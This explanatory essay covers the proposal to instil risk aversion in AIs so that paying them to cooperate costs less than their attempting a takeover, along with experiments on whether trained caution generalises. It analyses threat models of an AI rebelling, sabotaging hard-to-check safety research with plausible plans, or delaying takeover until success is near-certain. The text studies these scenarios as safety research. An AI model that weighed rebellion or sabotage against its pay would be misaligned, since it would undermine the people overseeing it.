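The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue in *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026) that developers should deliberately instil risk aversion. They consider an AI that turns out to have goals its developers didn't intend and might try to take control. Developers could give it something to lose by paying it to cooperate and, after some vetting, letting it spend the money as it likes. But if the AI is risk-neutral and expects a 50% chance of taking over the universe, developers would have to offer it more than half the universe, even if it fully trusted the offer.

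A risk-averse AI would be much cheaper. In their main example, the AI values w dollars of wealth at

1 − e^(−0.01w)

This is the same exponential utility as in the linear model, with r = 0.01 and a constant added. It never rises above 1, however large w is. Rebelling gives the AI a 50% chance of practically unlimited wealth and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 0.5. If the AI cooperates, it expects only a 51% chance that humans will keep their promise to pay x dollars. It prefers to cooperate if

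0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

The solution is any x above 100 × ln 51, which is just over $393. Thornley and MacAskill put the sufficient offer at about $394, or a wage of roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future pay at 10% a year.

The offer depends heavily on how much the AI trusts the people making it:

| Chance of payment, in the AI's view | Smallest sufficient offer |
|---|---|
| 100% | $69 |
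| 90% | $81 |
| 60% | $179 |
| 51% | $393 |
| 50.1% | $622 |
| 50% or less | None |

Rebellion is the AI's alternative here, as another job is the tenant's. This AI values a 50% chance of everything the same as a guaranteed $69. A 51% chance of $394 is worth $201 on average, so about $132 of that average compensates the AI for the risk that humans won't pay. The table also shows that no sum is enough once the AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay. Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit and intend the method for AIs that are not yet so powerful.

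They chose constant absolute risk aversion partly because an AI with this attitude doesn't become bolder as it gets richer. The attitude is also easy to reward accurately, since the right choice between two gambles doesn't depend on what else the AI owns. The exact value of r matters less. If r were 10,000 times smaller, the AI would be almost neutral about gambles of $1,000, and an offer of about $3.9 million would still be enough. If r were much larger, the AI might prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of receiving $394 honestly.

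This kind of risk aversion concerns money and other resources. Forethought distinguishes it from risk-averse reinforcement learning, which concerns the reward used in training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) is about risk-averse reinforcement learning. It describes how to train a single model so that users can adjust how cautious it is about low rewards when they run it.

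### A premium for noisy pay

If developers succeeded, the economists' objection to noisy outcome pay would apply again. This is an inference from the contract model's formulas, and nobody has tested it on a trained system. With r = 0.01 per dollar, the risk premium is 0.005 times the variance of pay. The table compares this premium with the exact premium for a coin flip that puts pay one standard deviation above or below its average.

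| Standard deviation of pay | Premium with normal noise | Premium for the coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | half a cent | half a cent |
| $10 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| $100 | $50 | $43 |
| $1,000 | $5,000 | $931 |

For payments of a few dollars, the agent is practically risk-neutral, and a designer can ignore the premium. For payments of hundreds or thousands, the premium is a large part of the bill. (The last row differs so much because normal noise has no lower limit, and this agent cares a great deal about extreme losses.)

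The best incentive strength changes in the same way. Suppose the agent would produce an average of V dollars if it kept the full result, and luck has a standard deviation of V. The formula for the best share then becomes

b = 1/(1 + 0.01V)

For a task worth $1, the agent should keep 99% of the result, and observing its effort would be worth half a cent. For a $100 task, it should keep half, and observing its effort would be worth $25. For a $10,000 task, it should keep about 1%, and observing its effort would be worth $4,950. The risk-based case for input pay therefore matters again for large jobs, though it remains negligible for small ones.

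These figures assume that the agent dislikes effort, as a farm worker does. An AI might not mind effort, and Thornley and MacAskill suggest training it to work equally hard whether it is rich or poor. In that case a very small share of the result would be enough. If the result has a standard deviation of $10,000 and the agent receives 0.1% of it, its pay has a standard deviation of $10 and the premium is 50 cents. Large payments are necessary only if the agent would gain a lot by doing something else.

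### Getting useful work from a cautious agent

Thornley and MacAskill argue that a risk-averse AI need not be too timid to manage a research programme or an investment fund. They say the AI would be cautious about its own money, and its employer can design its pay to offset that caution. Hedge funds already design pay this way, because most traders are risk-averse about their own wealth and their employers want them to take more risk with the fund's money.

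A payment rule from their appendix shows how this could work. In its simplest form, if a project earns y dollars, somewhere from 0 to just under 1,000, the employer pays the AI

−100 × ln(1 − y/1000)

The employer's payment makes a risk-averse AI behave as if it were risk-neutral. The AI's utility from the payment is exactly y/1000, where y is the project's result, so it cares only about the average result. A sure result of 500 earns it $69. An even gamble between 100 and 900 earns it either $11 or $230, and it values that gamble the same as the sure $69.

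However, the gamble costs the employer $120 on average, $51 more than the sure result. Designing the pay cleverly changes what the agent does without removing this premium, but scaling the payments down does remove it. If the rule uses y/100,000, the AI receives about 50 cents on average in either case, and the difference is a small fraction of a cent. The reply on usefulness is therefore strong as long as small payments are enough to motivate the AI.

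The case for paying AIs is weaker when people can't judge the work. In an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one critic argued that payment can elicit work only as good as the employer can measure, which is a serious limitation for AI safety research. An AI that wanted to undermine the research could hand in a plausible plan and collect the same fee as for a good one.

Thornley and MacAskill suggest auditing some of the work in depth, having another AI criticise it, or promising to pay years later, when people are better able to judge it. With a five-year delay and a 10% discount rate, the $394 offer rises to about $633. In general, they say, the AI must think the probability of being paid for good work is higher than the combined probabilities of rebelling successfully and being paid for bad work.

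The payment needed to get good work depends heavily on the evaluators. Suppose good work has a 90% chance of earning the payment, while sabotage has a 40% chance of leading to a takeover. If evaluators pay for the bad work 60% of the time when sabotage fails, an offer of $135 is enough to get good work. At 80%, the offer has to be $304. At 90%, evaluators can't tell good work from bad, and no offer is enough. Risk aversion makes moderately good evaluation sufficient, whereas a risk-neutral AI might gamble on sabotage anyway. But risk aversion doesn't help evaluators recognise good work, so an AI with no interest in rebelling could still learn to produce whatever impresses them. This is the distortion problem from the multitask models, and it is the same at any level of risk aversion r.

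*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes something closer to a fixed wage. If an AI has an unintended desire that is easy to satisfy, developers might satisfy it so that the AI can concentrate on helping with work that is hard to check. As with Holmström and Milgrom's contractor, the outcome depends on what the agent does when it has nothing further to gain.

Another objection is that failed rebellions would be useful warnings. A risk-neutral AI might attempt a takeover with little chance of success, which people would take seriously, whereas a risk-averse AI might wait until it was almost certain to win. In the online discussion, a defender of the proposal replied that relying on such warnings is dangerous, because the AI would need some real chance of winning before it tried, and that developers could instead pay a risk-averse AI to reveal its goals. The original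 commenter thought people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than complex laboratory evidence obtained through a deal. The defender then suggested a simpler test, in which anyone with access to the AI gives it some money, tells it to donate the money to a particular charity, and sees whether it obeys. This might still be less convincing than a failed takeover, but it is cheap and many people could repeat it.

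In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a reader asked whether paying AIs to admit to bad goals would encourage them to acquire such goals. The reply was that AIs are paid first, whether or not they confess, because what they buy reveals what they want.

### Training on small prizes, testing on enormous ones

It seems easy to make a model choose cautiously on the kind of question it was trained on. Thornley and MacAskill cite a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and co-authors trained GPT-4o on only 32 examples, after which it made risk-averse choices and described itself as risk-averse. But developers can afford to offer only small prizes in training, and the proposal is useful only if the model is still cautious when it has a chance of taking over the world.

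In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this with written choices. They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, with a target of r = 0.01. They then offered it resources up to 98 orders of magnitude larger as prizes. The model could choose "Cooperate", which gave a higher chance of a smaller prize, or a risky option with a lower chance of a far larger one.

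| Method | Safe choices at the highest stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Activation steering (adjusting the model's internal signals as it runs) | 39% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Training on worked examples | about 70% |
| The same, with some questions where the best options tie | about 70% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other small models. They conclude that trained risk aversion can carry over to very high stakes, but not yet consistently enough to be a reliable safeguard. The remaining failures matter more when a model chooses repeatedly. If a model made the safe choice 70% of the time and its choices were independent, it would choose safely five times in a row only 17% of the time.

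The 98 orders of magnitude also make the test sound harder than it is. With r = 0.01, utility is above 0.9999 at $1,000, so all larger prizes are worth practically the same. When the prizes are huge, a model can get the right answer by choosing the option with the best chance of a good result, and it may have learned that rule instead of a utility function. The rule might be enough to prevent a rebellion, but it could also lead the model to prefer petty theft to honest pay.

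The harder test is whether a model stays cautious when the question format changes. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, compared Zhang and colleagues' methods with training on a description of a cautious character. The description includes statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and sets r at 0.01. At that level, the model should prefer a sure $39 to a coin flip for $100 or nothing, but prefer the coin flip to a sure $37. During training, a copy of the model that could see the description scored the model's answers to 960 open-ended situations, none of which used the lottery test's format.

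The models then faced four new versions of the test. In one, the model had to act through a software tool instead of picking an answer. In the others, the choice was part of a larger piece of work, the prompt used words such as "likely" instead of numbers, or the model divided a budget freely. On two Qwen models, the methods that trained directly on lottery questions produced the right choice only 46% to 57% of the time, averaged over the four versions. The best character-trained models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time. Without a list of options, models trained on lottery questions often answered in their usual template and put the whole budget into the gamble.

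Results like these are a good reason not to infer an agent's conduct from a lottery score. They are less conclusive about which training method is better. Dhoot and colleagues reported the best of twelve descriptions for each model, and on two Gemma models the lottery-based methods did as well or better. After character training, the larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

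As a side effect, character training also made all four models more likely to say that they preferred immediate rewards. If that preference were real, delayed payment for hard-to-judge work would cost more. An AI that discounted the future at 50% a year would need a promise of about $3,000 to wait five years, compared with $633 at 10%.
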